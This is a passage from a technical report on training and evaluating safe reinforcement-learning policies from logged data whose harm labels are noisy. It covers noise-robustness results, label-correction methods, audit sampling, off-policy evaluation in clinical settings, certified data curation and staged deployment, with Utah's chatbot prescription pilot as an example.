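|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 16.3 | 15.9 | 24.4 | 17.2 | 7% |
| Hopper | 18.0 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 49.0 | 8% |
| AntRun | 23.0 | 21.0 | 18.8 | 25.8 | 37% |
| CarRun | 21.4 | 17.8 | 11.7 | 27.4 | 19% |

The TraCeS paper concludes that its method tolerates moderate noise and usually becomes more cautious as noise increases. That fits AntRun and CarRun with up to 10% noise, where both cost and reward fell, but in Hopper, 5% noise pushed the average cost over the limit and 20% raised it to almost twice the limit. Results also varied widely between runs. At 20% noise, the standard deviation of Hopper's cost was 55.2, larger than the average, so a hospital that trained and deployed a single policy could not count on getting an average result.

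Random flips are also easier to overcome than a reviewer's mistakes. In these runs, TraCeS received a verdict every 20 steps, so a wrong verdict usually had correct ones on either side. If flips are independent and affect 20% of verdicts, the majority of five neighboring verdicts is wrong only about 6% of the time. By contrast, a reviewer who overlooks an injury will probably overlook it again at the next checkpoint.

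Gelo and colleagues tested two kinds of error in their highway task. In the first, they moved the stop in each unsafe drive up to 15 steps earlier or later, in multiples of five. In the second, they flipped the verdicts of a random 20% of drives, so an unsafe drive lost its label and a safe one received a stop at a random step. They trained three policies per condition and evaluated each on 1,000 drives.

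Gelo and colleagues report that rewards remained stable and that violations rose less with their method, RCI, than with two simpler ones, but they show the violation rates only in a chart. Moving a stop is a mild test because the drive keeps its total cost of 1 and only the timing is wrong. Flipping labels is a more serious test. They call the flips "adversarial", but an actual adversary would choose which labels to change. They also kept the budget that had worked best with clean labels, and a real log doesn't have clean labels.

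Li and colleagues corrupted 5%, 10% and 30% of their preference labels and measured the 2-Wasserstein distance between the learned and true cost distributions. This distance is 0 when the distributions match and grows with the amount of rearranging needed to turn one into the other.

| Wrong labels | Goal: with dead zone | Goal: standard model | Driving: with dead zone | Driving: standard model |
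|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.8 | 42.7 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| 5% | 24.5 | 53.4 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 10% | 36.8 | 60.1 | 7.3 | 7.2 |
| 30% | 82.8 | 79.6 | 9.4 | 10.2 |

In the Goal task, the dead zone kept its advantage at 10% noise and lost it at 30%. In the driving task, it had almost no advantage to begin with. However, the paper doesn't report how safe the policies trained on noisy labels were, and the distance is a poor substitute because it doesn't distinguish costs that are too high from costs that are too low. In the paper's Goal experiments with clean labels, a distance of 33.5 corresponded to a true cost of 27.5, well over the limit of 20, while a distance of 29.1 corresponded to a safe cost of 16.5.

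Burnwal and colleagues tested OSIL on a navigation task called Point-Circle2. They replaced 10%, 20% or 50% of the 50 flagged episodes with ordinary ones from the mixed log. At 20%, OSIL still did better than the comparison methods, but its performance declined as the share of replaced episodes grew.

The averages help explain why it coped. Flagged episodes in this task had an average cost of 248, compared with 130 for those in the mixed log. Even with half of the flagged episodes replaced, their average would be about 189, so a flagged episode would still usually be worse than an ordinary one. The test covers only false alarms among the flagged episodes and adds no new missed harms.

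None of the four teams made the chance of an error depend on the action. Their results are therefore evidence about random mistakes, such as a reviewer clicking the wrong button, but offer little evidence about a labeling process that consistently misses one kind of danger. An experiment closer to the SHRP 2 search would remove the unsafe label only from simulated drives in which the car never braked hard or swerved, then compare the effect with that of removing the same number of labels at random. Any larger rise in violations in the first case would show how much the pattern of errors matters.

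Haroon and Fleming left out labeling errors to study their algorithm on its own. Their method includes a statistical test on a random sample of labeled episodes, and the test is exact only if the labels are correct. If 40% of unsafe episodes were labeled safe and no safe episodes were labeled unsafe, a set with 5% of its episodes labeled unsafe would actually contain 8.3% unsafe episodes.

### What each correction needs to know

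Several remedies exist, but they require different information, and most were designed for ordinary classification or noisy cost estimates. The table applies them to drugs A and B, whose true harm rates are 4% and 12%, with a true budget of 5%.

| Method | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded labels without correction | 4.0% | 3.0% | both |
| Correction with the log's average missed-harm rate | 4.9% | 3.7% | both |
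| Correction with each drug's own missed-harm rate | 4.0% | 12.0% | A only |
| Pessimistic ensemble with plenty of data | about 4% | about 3% | both |
| Worst case, if missed-harm rates are 0–10% for A and 50–90% for B | 4.4% | 30.0% | A only |

**Noise-corrected losses.** A loss is the penalty a model receives in training for a wrong prediction. Natarajan and colleagues showed in 2013 how to adjust it so that, on average, training on wrong labels gives the same result as training on correct ones. With the formula from *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) rewritten for harm labels, the corrected losses are

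for a case labeled harmful: [(1 − a) × loss if harmful − m × loss if safe] / (1 − a − m)

for a case labeled safe: [(1 − m) × loss if safe − a × loss if harmful] / (1 − a − m)

For a cost model trained on squared errors, this is the same as replacing each recorded label with

(recorded label − a)/(1 − a − m)

With a = 0.01 and m = 0.4, a recorded harm becomes 1.68 and a recorded "safe" becomes −0.017. Among truly harmful cases, 60% get 1.68 and 40% get −0.017, so the average is 1. Among truly safe cases, the average is 0.

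The correction makes the estimates less stable. At the 78% missed-harm rate found in the random Bluesky sample, each recorded harm would count as about 4.5 harms, so a few unusual posts could change the result a lot. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) also notes that the corrected loss can be negative even when the original loss never is. With the logarithmic loss that many classifiers use, a flexible model can then lower its loss without limit by predicting no chance of harm for a case labeled safe.

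The larger difficulty is that the method needs the error rates. *Peer Loss Functions* calls this requirement a bottleneck and proposes an alternative that avoids it. *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting* (2014) estimates the rates from the noisy data. It assumes that some case is almost certainly safe, so any chance of a "harmful" label there must come from false alarms. It therefore uses the lowest predicted chance of a "harmful" label in the data as the false-alarm rate. Likewise, it uses the lowest predicted chance of a "safe" label as the missed-harm rate.

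The second estimate requires some cases that are almost certain to end in harm, and a hospital log may have none. Suppose the riskiest decision harms 20% of patients, with a = 0.01 and m = 0.4. That decision would be labeled "safe" 87% of the time, so the method would estimate a missed-harm rate of 87% instead of 40%. The corrected costs would then be five times too high.

The case is simpler when some labels are missing but none are wrong. *Unbiased Loss Functions for Multilabel Classification with Missing Labels* (2021) treats missing labels as a special kind of label noise and relates them to learning from positive and unlabeled examples. Methods for this kind of learning need the true share of harmful cases instead of an error rate. A platform could estimate this share from a random sample, as Meta does for prevalence. If 3% of posts are harmful and 1% are correctly labeled harmful, two-thirds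 of the harmful posts are unlabeled.

*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) generalizes Natarajan's correction to error rates that vary from case to case. But as *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) explains, loss correction then requires knowing the error rates for each case. With only the average rate of 19%, the corrected labels still make drug B look safer than drug A. An analyst would need at least separate rates for the actions the policy can choose between.

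**Tightened budgets.** If the error rates are the same for every action, the analyst can leave the labels alone and change the recorded budget to

a + (1 − a − m)d

If the true budget is 5%, the false-alarm rate is 1% and the missed-harm rate is 40%, the recorded budget should be 3.95%. Adjusting the budget this way requires the same information as the corrected loss and is easier to apply, but it fails for drugs A and B because no single limit can reverse their order.

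Li and colleagues tried stricter limits of 18, 15 and 10 with the standard Bradley–Terry model in the Goal task, where the true limit was 20. The true cost fell, but the policies balanced reward and cost less well than those with the dead zone. The researchers also point out that with preference labels the limit is implicit in people's judgments, so an analyst may have no number to lower.

**Pessimistic cost estimates.** Guo and colleagues train several cost models and use an estimate above their average:

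pessimistic cost = mean of the models + k × their standard deviation

If five models estimate a drug's harm rate at 2%, 3%, 3%, 3% and 4%, the mean is 3% and the standard deviation is about 0.6%. Adding k = 2 standard deviations to the mean gives an estimate of about 4.3%. The method needs no error rates, but someone has to choose k. In four simulated movement tasks, the full algorithm kept the cost below the limit every time, while each of six other methods exceeded it at least once. The simulator supplied correct costs in all of these tests.

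The spread between the models' predictions shows where data are scarce, but not where all the models share an error. With thousands of records of drug B, every model would predict about 3%, and the pessimistic estimate would be barely higher. An analyst could make the spread more useful by training the models on labels from different reviewers, or on labels corrected with different plausible error rates.

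Gao and colleagues' method, MICE, uses another form of pessimism. It stores states in which a cost occurred and adds an extra cost to new states that resemble them. The extra cost grows when the long-run cost estimates are lower than the costs measured in recent episodes, and shrinks when they are higher. In their tests, this greatly reduced violations with little loss of reward. But MICE can't correct a harm that nobody labeled, because it stores only states with recorded costs and adjusts the extra cost by comparing estimates with those records. The adjustment also needs new episodes from the current policy, which a fixed log can't provide.

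**Robust constraints.** A fourth approach comes from research on fairness, where a program may have to treat groups equally although the records of group membership contain errors. *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) bounds how unfair a program can be to the true groups when it is fair to the recorded ones. The paper also presents two training methods that guarantee fairness to the true groups. In two case studies, these methods gave better results than treating the records as correct.

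The same idea applied to safety costs would require a policy to meet its budget under every set of error rates that the analyst considers possible:

maximize E[Σ r] subject to (highest true cost consistent with the labels) ≤ d

This needs only a range for each error rate, but the range has to hold for the new policy as well as for the log. Across the log of drugs A and B, recorded and true harm differ by 0.9 percentage points. Adding that margin to B's recorded rate of 3% would give 3.9%, but B's true rate is 12%. With a separate range for each drug, as in the last row of the table, the constraint correctly rejects B.

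A wide range of possible missed-harm rates makes the policy cautious. Suppose a third drug has a recorded harm rate of 2% and a true rate of 2.5%, but doctors used it so rarely that its missed-harm rate could be from 0% to 80%. Its worst-case harm rate is 10%, so the robust constraint would limit its use even though it is safer than drug A. Checking more of its cases would narrow the range.

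## How can labels and policies be checked without a simulator?

Without a simulator, an analyst first has to find out how often the labels are wrong, and then use episodes produced by other decision-makers to estimate how much harm a new policy would cause. Old records can't fully settle how harmful the policy would be, so the remaining check is to introduce it gradually and watch for harm.

### How large an audit sample has to be

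An audit sample, in which careful reviewers relabel random cases, gives estimates of the missed-harm rate and the false-alarm rate, each with an approximate 95% interval of

rate ± 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) / n)

The n for the false-alarm rate is the number of truly safe cases in the sample, and the n for the missed-harm rate is the number of truly harmful ones. This makes the missed-harm rate hard to measure when harm is rare. If harm occurs in 1% of cases, a sample of 1,000 has about 990 safe cases, enough to measure a false-alarm rate of 4% to within 1.2 percentage points, but only about 10 harmful cases. If the original labels missed 4 of those 10, an exact 95% interval for the missed-harm rate runs from 12% to 74%.

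Measuring a missed-harm rate of 40% to within 10 points takes about 92 harmful cases, which means about 9,200 cases in total if 1% are harmful. Reviewing them at 20 minutes per chart would take more than 3,000 hours.

Stratified sampling reduces the auditing work. The analyst divides the log into groups, samples the groups at different rates, and weights each audited case by the number of cases it represents. In the invented log below, a cost model has given each of the 100,000 cases a risk score.

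| Group | Cases | Truly harmful | Audited | Cases represented by each audited case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled harmful | 2,000 | 600 | 400 | 5 |
| Labeled safe, high risk score | 8,000 | 320 | 1,000 | 8 |
| Labeled safe, low risk score | 90,000 | 80 | 1,600 | 56 |

The labels miss 400 of the 1,000 harmful cases. A simple random sample of 3,000 would contain about 30 harmful cases and estimate the missed-harm rate to within 18 percentage points. The stratified sample is the same size but contains about 160 harmful cases and estimates the rate to within 10 percentage points.

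The low-risk group is worth reviewing because it contains the harms that both the labels and the cost model miss. Reviewers would expect to find only one or two harmful cases among 1,600, but each represents 56 cases in the log. If the other groups turn out as expected, finding none in this group would give a missed-harm rate of 35%, and finding three would give 45%.

The analyst should also sample separately from each action that the new policy might favor, since missed-harm rates can differ between actions. An audit measures errors only against its own reviewers' judgments. Klopotowska and colleagues' two expert teams often disagreed, so they would have reported different error rates for the same labels.

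### Combining AI labels with human ones

An AI model can label a whole log cheaply, but its errors distort the estimated harm rate. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced a way to correct the estimate with a small random sample of human labels. In the simplest version, which *PERRY* (2025) sets out, the analyst takes the average AI label across the log and adds the average difference between the human and AI labels in the sample. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a more flexible version with a weight λ:

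estimated harm rate = human rate in the sample + λ × (AI rate in the rest of the log − AI rate in the sample)

Suppose an AI model makes errors about as often as Gemini 3.5 Flash did on random Bluesky posts. Reviewers label 1,000 random posts and find 24 harmful. The model flags 29 of those posts, 16 of them correctly, and 3.3% of another 100,000 posts. Because it flagged only 2.9% of the sample, the sample probably contains a slightly smaller share of harmful posts than the log does, so the formula raises the reviewers' estimate of 2.4%.

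| Method | Estimated harm rate | 95% interval (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels alone | 3.3% | ±0.11 |
| Human labels alone (λ = 0) | 2.4% | ±0.95 |
| Combined, λ = 1 | 2.8% | ±0.90 |
| Combined, λ = 0.54 | 2.6% | ±0.76 |

Using the AI labels alone gives the narrowest confidence interval, but only because the calculation leaves out the model's errors. Intervals calculated this way missed the true value in all the real tasks that *Prediction-Powered Inference* tested.

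With λ = 1, the AI labels barely help, because the model's mistakes add almost as much noise as its correct flags remove. The best λ for yes-or-no labels is the share of flagged posts that are harmful minus the share of unflagged posts that are harmful. Here that is 16/29 − 8/971, or 0.54. With this λ, the estimate is about as precise as one from 1,500 human labels alone, so the AI labels save about 500 human ones.

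For any fixed λ, the estimate is right on average, even if the AI model is biased. But the method assumes the human labels are correct, so it can't correct for harms that both the reviewers and the model miss. It also estimates only the overall rate and doesn't correct individual labels.

### Estimating a new policy's harm from old episodes

Accurate labels show how much harm the logging policy caused. To estimate what a different policy would cause, an analyst can use off-policy evaluation. Its basic form, importance sampling, gives more weight to the episodes that the new policy would have been more likely to produce:

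weight of an episode = product over its steps of (new policy's probability of the logged action / logging policy's probability of it)

estimated cost = Σ (weight × cost) / Σ weight

Suppose doctors in the invented hospital gave the stronger treatment, B, to 200 of 1,000 patients and the milder one, A, to the other 800. Treatment B harmed 20 patients and A harmed 16. A new policy would give B to 60% of patients instead of 20%. Each patient who received B then has a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3, and each patient who received A has a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The estimated harm rate is

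(20 × 3 + 16 × 0.5) / (200 × 3 + 800 × 0.5) = 68/1,000 = 6.8%

which is correct, since B harms 10% of patients and A harms 2%. But the estimate is less precise than 1,000 patients would suggest, because it relies mostly on the 200 who received B. *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (2019) recommends checking the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (Σ weight)² / Σ weight²

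Here it is 1,000²/2,000, so the log is worth about 500 patients.

The weights multiply across decisions, so the effective sample size can fall sharply as the number of decisions grows. If the new policy made the same shift at each of 18 independent steps, the effective sample size would halve 18 times, and about 262,000 stays would be equivalent to one. A smaller shift, from 20% to 30% at each step, would leave an effective sample size of about a third of the logged stays.

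If the new policy always recommends a single treatment, only stays in which the clinicians' decisions matched every recommendation count toward an importance sampling estimate. The safest policy in Yan and colleagues' study agreed with the clinicians in 55% of decisions. If each decision matched independently at that rate, about one 18-step stay in 47,000 would match completely. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) gives this shortage of usable records as a reason why importance sampling is unreliable for sepsis.

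Recent studies show the same problem. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to suggest treatments that clinicians might choose, and used a second model to pick among them. They evaluated the policy on 500 patients from MIMIC-III, but the effective sample size was 1.9. One patient carried two-thirds of the total weight, even though the researchers had capped each step's ratio at 20.

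Pei and colleagues still estimate that their policy outperforms the clinicians by 0.214 on a scale from −1 to 1, with a 95% interval from 0.091 to 0.300. Their estimate combines the weighted records with a model's predictions of long-term outcomes. It depends heavily on those predictions because the weighted records have an effective sample size of only about two patients. The interval also leaves out the uncertainty from training the models. The researchers acknowledge these problems and don't claim that the policy would reduce deaths.

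More patients don't necessarily help. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) studied 44,894 stroke patients in South Korea, with only two treatment decisions each, and found an effective sample size of about 94 patients, or 0.21%.

Rhee therefore relied mainly on fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a separate model to predict the total reward or cost of a given policy. This avoids the weights, but the model has to extrapolate wherever the log contains few similar decisions. Fitted Q-evaluation is still better than trusting the training algorithm's estimates for its own policy, which were 5 to 131 times higher in Rhee's experiments.

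### Why wrong labels pass into the estimate

Off-policy evaluation corrects for a change in decisions, not for errors in the labels. If the hospital in the example recorded only half of the harms from treatment B, the estimate would fall from 6.8% to

(10 × 3 + 16 × 0.5) / 1,000 = 3.8%

The policy would then seem to meet a budget of 5%. The effective sample size would still be 500, because its formula doesn't use the labels. Fitted Q-evaluation has the same weakness, since its model learns from the recorded costs.

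Rhee found a related problem in the stroke records. The reward was based mainly on each patient's disability after three months, which depends on both the severity of the stroke and the treatment. In fitted Q-evaluation, the learned policy appeared better than the doctors' decisions (p = 0.048), and adding a penalty for early deterioration strengthened the evidence (p = 0.0002). A standard check for unrecorded confounders also seemed reassuring.

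Rhee then subtracted the amount predicted by a patient's condition before treatment from both parts of the reward. The estimated improvement fell by three-quarters, and the remainder was not statistically significant (p = 0.29). Rhee calls the subtraction a stress test, not a measurement of the treatment's effect. These were reward labels, but a cost label based on death or disability could similarly make the estimated harm partly reflect how severe patients' conditions were before treatment.

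### What a simulated trial found

Researchers have to run a policy to learn whether retrospective evaluation predicts its real performance. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) did this with virtual patients who had type 1 diabetes. A trained program stood in for a competent clinician and adjusted insulin at irregular intervals of 10 minutes to 2 hours. The researchers trained new policies on the original records and on versions averaged over fixed time windows, then compared the predictions of fitted Q-evaluation with the policies' performance in the simulator.

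Fitted Q-evaluation predicted returns fairly accurately on the original records. On records averaged into two- or four-hour windows, it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times the baseline for policies that actually matched the simulated clinician or did worse. Every policy trained on the four-hour records did worse than the clinician. Four-hour windows are standard in sepsis research, including the studies by Liang and colleagues and by Yan and colleagues.

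Averaging records over time windows can make an effect appear to come before its cause. Suppose a nurse sees high blood glucose at 9:00 and raises the insulin dose at 9:14. If the data pair each dose with measurements from the previous window, the nurse seems to have raised the dose before the high reading. In real intensive care records, Frost and colleagues found this reversal in more than 70% of the cases where staff adjusted insulin after an abnormal reading. Evaluating a policy on the same averaged records can't reveal the problem, because the evaluation model learns the same false pattern as the policy.

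The accurate predictions on the original records are encouraging, but the simulator calculated the reward exactly, so the trial didn't test how well evaluation works when the labels are wrong. The trial was also about insulin, and the results may differ for sepsis treatment.

### Certifying the training set

Haroon and Fleming designed certified safety curation, published in September 2026, to check the data before anyone trains a policy on it. The method works as follows:

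1. A labeler compares pairs of short clips and says which is safer. From 1,000 comparisons, a model learns a safety score for each state.
2. The average score of its states becomes the score of each episode.
3. The labeler examines 200 randomly chosen episodes and says whether each one exceeded the cost budget.
4. A statistical test uses these answers to check whether at most 25% of the episodes with the highest scores are unsafe. It starts with the top 15% of the log. If that selection passes, it tries the top 20%, and so on down to the top 70%, stopping at the first failure.
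5. A policy learns to imitate the largest selection that passed. If the first test fails, the method refuses to issue a certificate and falls back on a cautious selection marked as uncertified.

The test computes the probability of seeing so few unsafe episodes if slightly more than 25% of the selection were unsafe. The selection passes if that probability is at most 10%. Only the labeled episodes inside the selection count, so the top 15% of the log contains about 30 of the 200 labeled episodes. At most 4 of those 30 (13%) can be unsafe, so the unsafe share of a selection must be well below 25% for it to pass reliably.

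The method guarantees that it will certify a selection with more than 25% unsafe episodes in at most 10% of runs. Among the certificates it does issue, the share that are wrong can be higher than 10%. In the Ant task, where a simulated robot has to keep below a speed limit, the method issued a certificate in fewer than 1% of repeated trials, and all of those certificates were wrong. A certificate is more trustworthy when the method would issue one in most random draws, and we can roughly estimate how often it would from the labels.

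### Safe policies without certificates, and clean data without a safe policy

In tests on 15 simulated tasks, 12 of the resulting policies kept their average cost within the budget, but the method certified the training set in only 4 tasks. The other eight safe policies came from uncertified training sets. The certification test is stricter than necessary, partly because it counts an episode with a cost of 26 as unsafe when the budget is 25, although a policy can learn acceptable behavior from such an episode.

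Training on mostly or entirely safe episodes can also produce an unsafe policy. In the Swimmer task, only 14.5% of the selected episodes were unsafe, but the policy had an average cost of 58.9, almost three times the budget of 20. This was a fallback selection, so no certificate was wrong, but its share of unsafe episodes was well within the certified limit. Another policy, trained only on Swimmer episodes within the budget, still had an average cost of 36.8. A policy that imitates episodes makes small mistakes, which can lead it into situations that the selected episodes don't contain.

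Haroon and Fleming also tried a common alternative that keeps every episode but gives more weight to safer steps. Even when they used the exact cost of each step, the policy exceeded the budget in seven of nine tasks. In Ant, its average cost was 169 against a budget of 20.

They explain this with an example in which every step offers a safe action and a risky one. A fifth of the logged episodes are safe throughout, and in the rest each action has a 70% chance of being safe, so 76% of all logged actions are safe. If training gives each safe action 20 times the weight of a risky one, the policy chooses the safe action at 98.4% of steps, but it completes 100 steps without a risky action only 21% of the time. A policy that imitates only the fully safe episodes never takes a risky action.

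Weighting steps worked in one navigation task, where stronger weights based on the learned safety scores kept the cost within the budget but reduced the reward by about a third. In two similar tasks, the cost stayed over the budget at every setting.

### What a certificate means when the labels are wrong

The guarantee depends on the 200 labels, which contained no errors in these tests. When the researchers added errors to the comparisons instead, the rate of false certificates stayed within the 10% limit.

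Suppose a labeler misses a fifth of unsafe episodes and raises no false alarms. If 25% of the selected episodes would be labeled unsafe, the true share is

0.25 / 0.8 = 31.25%

To keep the true share at 25%, the analyst would have to test for a labeled share of 20%. With 30 labeled episodes from a large log, the selection could contain at most 2 instead of 4 that the labeler called unsafe, so the method would refuse more often.

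This calculation assumes that the labeler misses a fifth of the unsafe episodes in the selection as well as in the log. The share missed in the selection may be higher if the same person also made the comparisons. Imagine a log with 500 safe drives, 400 with dangers the labeler notices and 100 with dangers the labeler always misses, such as smooth but very close passes. The labeler misses a fifth of the unsafe drives overall. The scores would rank the 100 drives with close passes among the safe ones, so a selection would contain about one of them for every five truly safe drives. If the labeler would call 25% of the selection unsafe, the true share would be

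0.25 + 0.75/6 = 37.5%

An independent audit of the selected episodes could reveal the difference, provided that its reviewers can recognize the danger.

### Introducing the policy in stages

Haroon and Fleming could also check the trained policies directly, by running them and recording whether each new episode exceeded the budget. They found with 90% confidence that at most 22.4% of episodes across the 15 tasks exceeded it, compared with 62.7% for policies that imitated the whole log. In a hospital, each new episode would mean treating a patient with the policy. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of learned treatment policies and found that 45 used only historical data, 2 used a simulated environment and 3 tested a policy prospectively in people.

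An operator can limit the danger by expanding the policy's role in stages:

1. The policy makes recommendations that nobody follows, and reviewers examine the ones that differ from the clinicians' choices. This can reveal obvious mistakes, but not what would have happened to the patients.
2. A clinician approves or rejects each recommendation. Outcomes now become visible, but only for recommendations that the clinician accepted.
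3. The policy decides alone for a small, randomly chosen group of patients, while clinicians treat a comparison group. A rule set in advance stops the trial if harm exceeds a limit.
4. The operator expands the policy's use but continues to audit random cases, since patients and treatments change.

The early stages can detect only large increases in harm. Even if none of 300 patients is harmed, the true rate of harm could still be about 1%. A randomized trial needs about 2,300 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 1% to 2%. If the hospital misses half of the harms in each group, the trial needs about 4,700 patients per group, so accurate labels are as important during the trial as before it.

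Utah's trials of automated prescribing show how hard it can be to agree on when to expand. Utah became the first US state to let a chatbot, made by Doctronic, renew prescriptions without a doctor. State and federal laws don't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived the requirements and the US Food and Drug Administration signaled that it did not plan to intervene, according to KUER's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). In July 2026, the state's medical board wanted the pilot stopped, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*. By October, the experiment had instead grown to include pilots with Doctronic and three other companies, and two large health systems had signed on, according to Bruce (2026) in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*.

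If the state and the board had agreed on a harm limit before the first renewal, they would have had a shared basis for deciding whether to stop or expand the chatbot renewals. Someone would also have to look for the harm, because a wrongly renewed drug may injure a patient weeks later, and the hospital that treats the injury may not know that a chatbot renewed the prescription. Instead of waiting for complaints, the monitors would need to follow up a random sample of patients whose prescriptions the chatbot renewed and a comparable group whose doctors renewed theirs.
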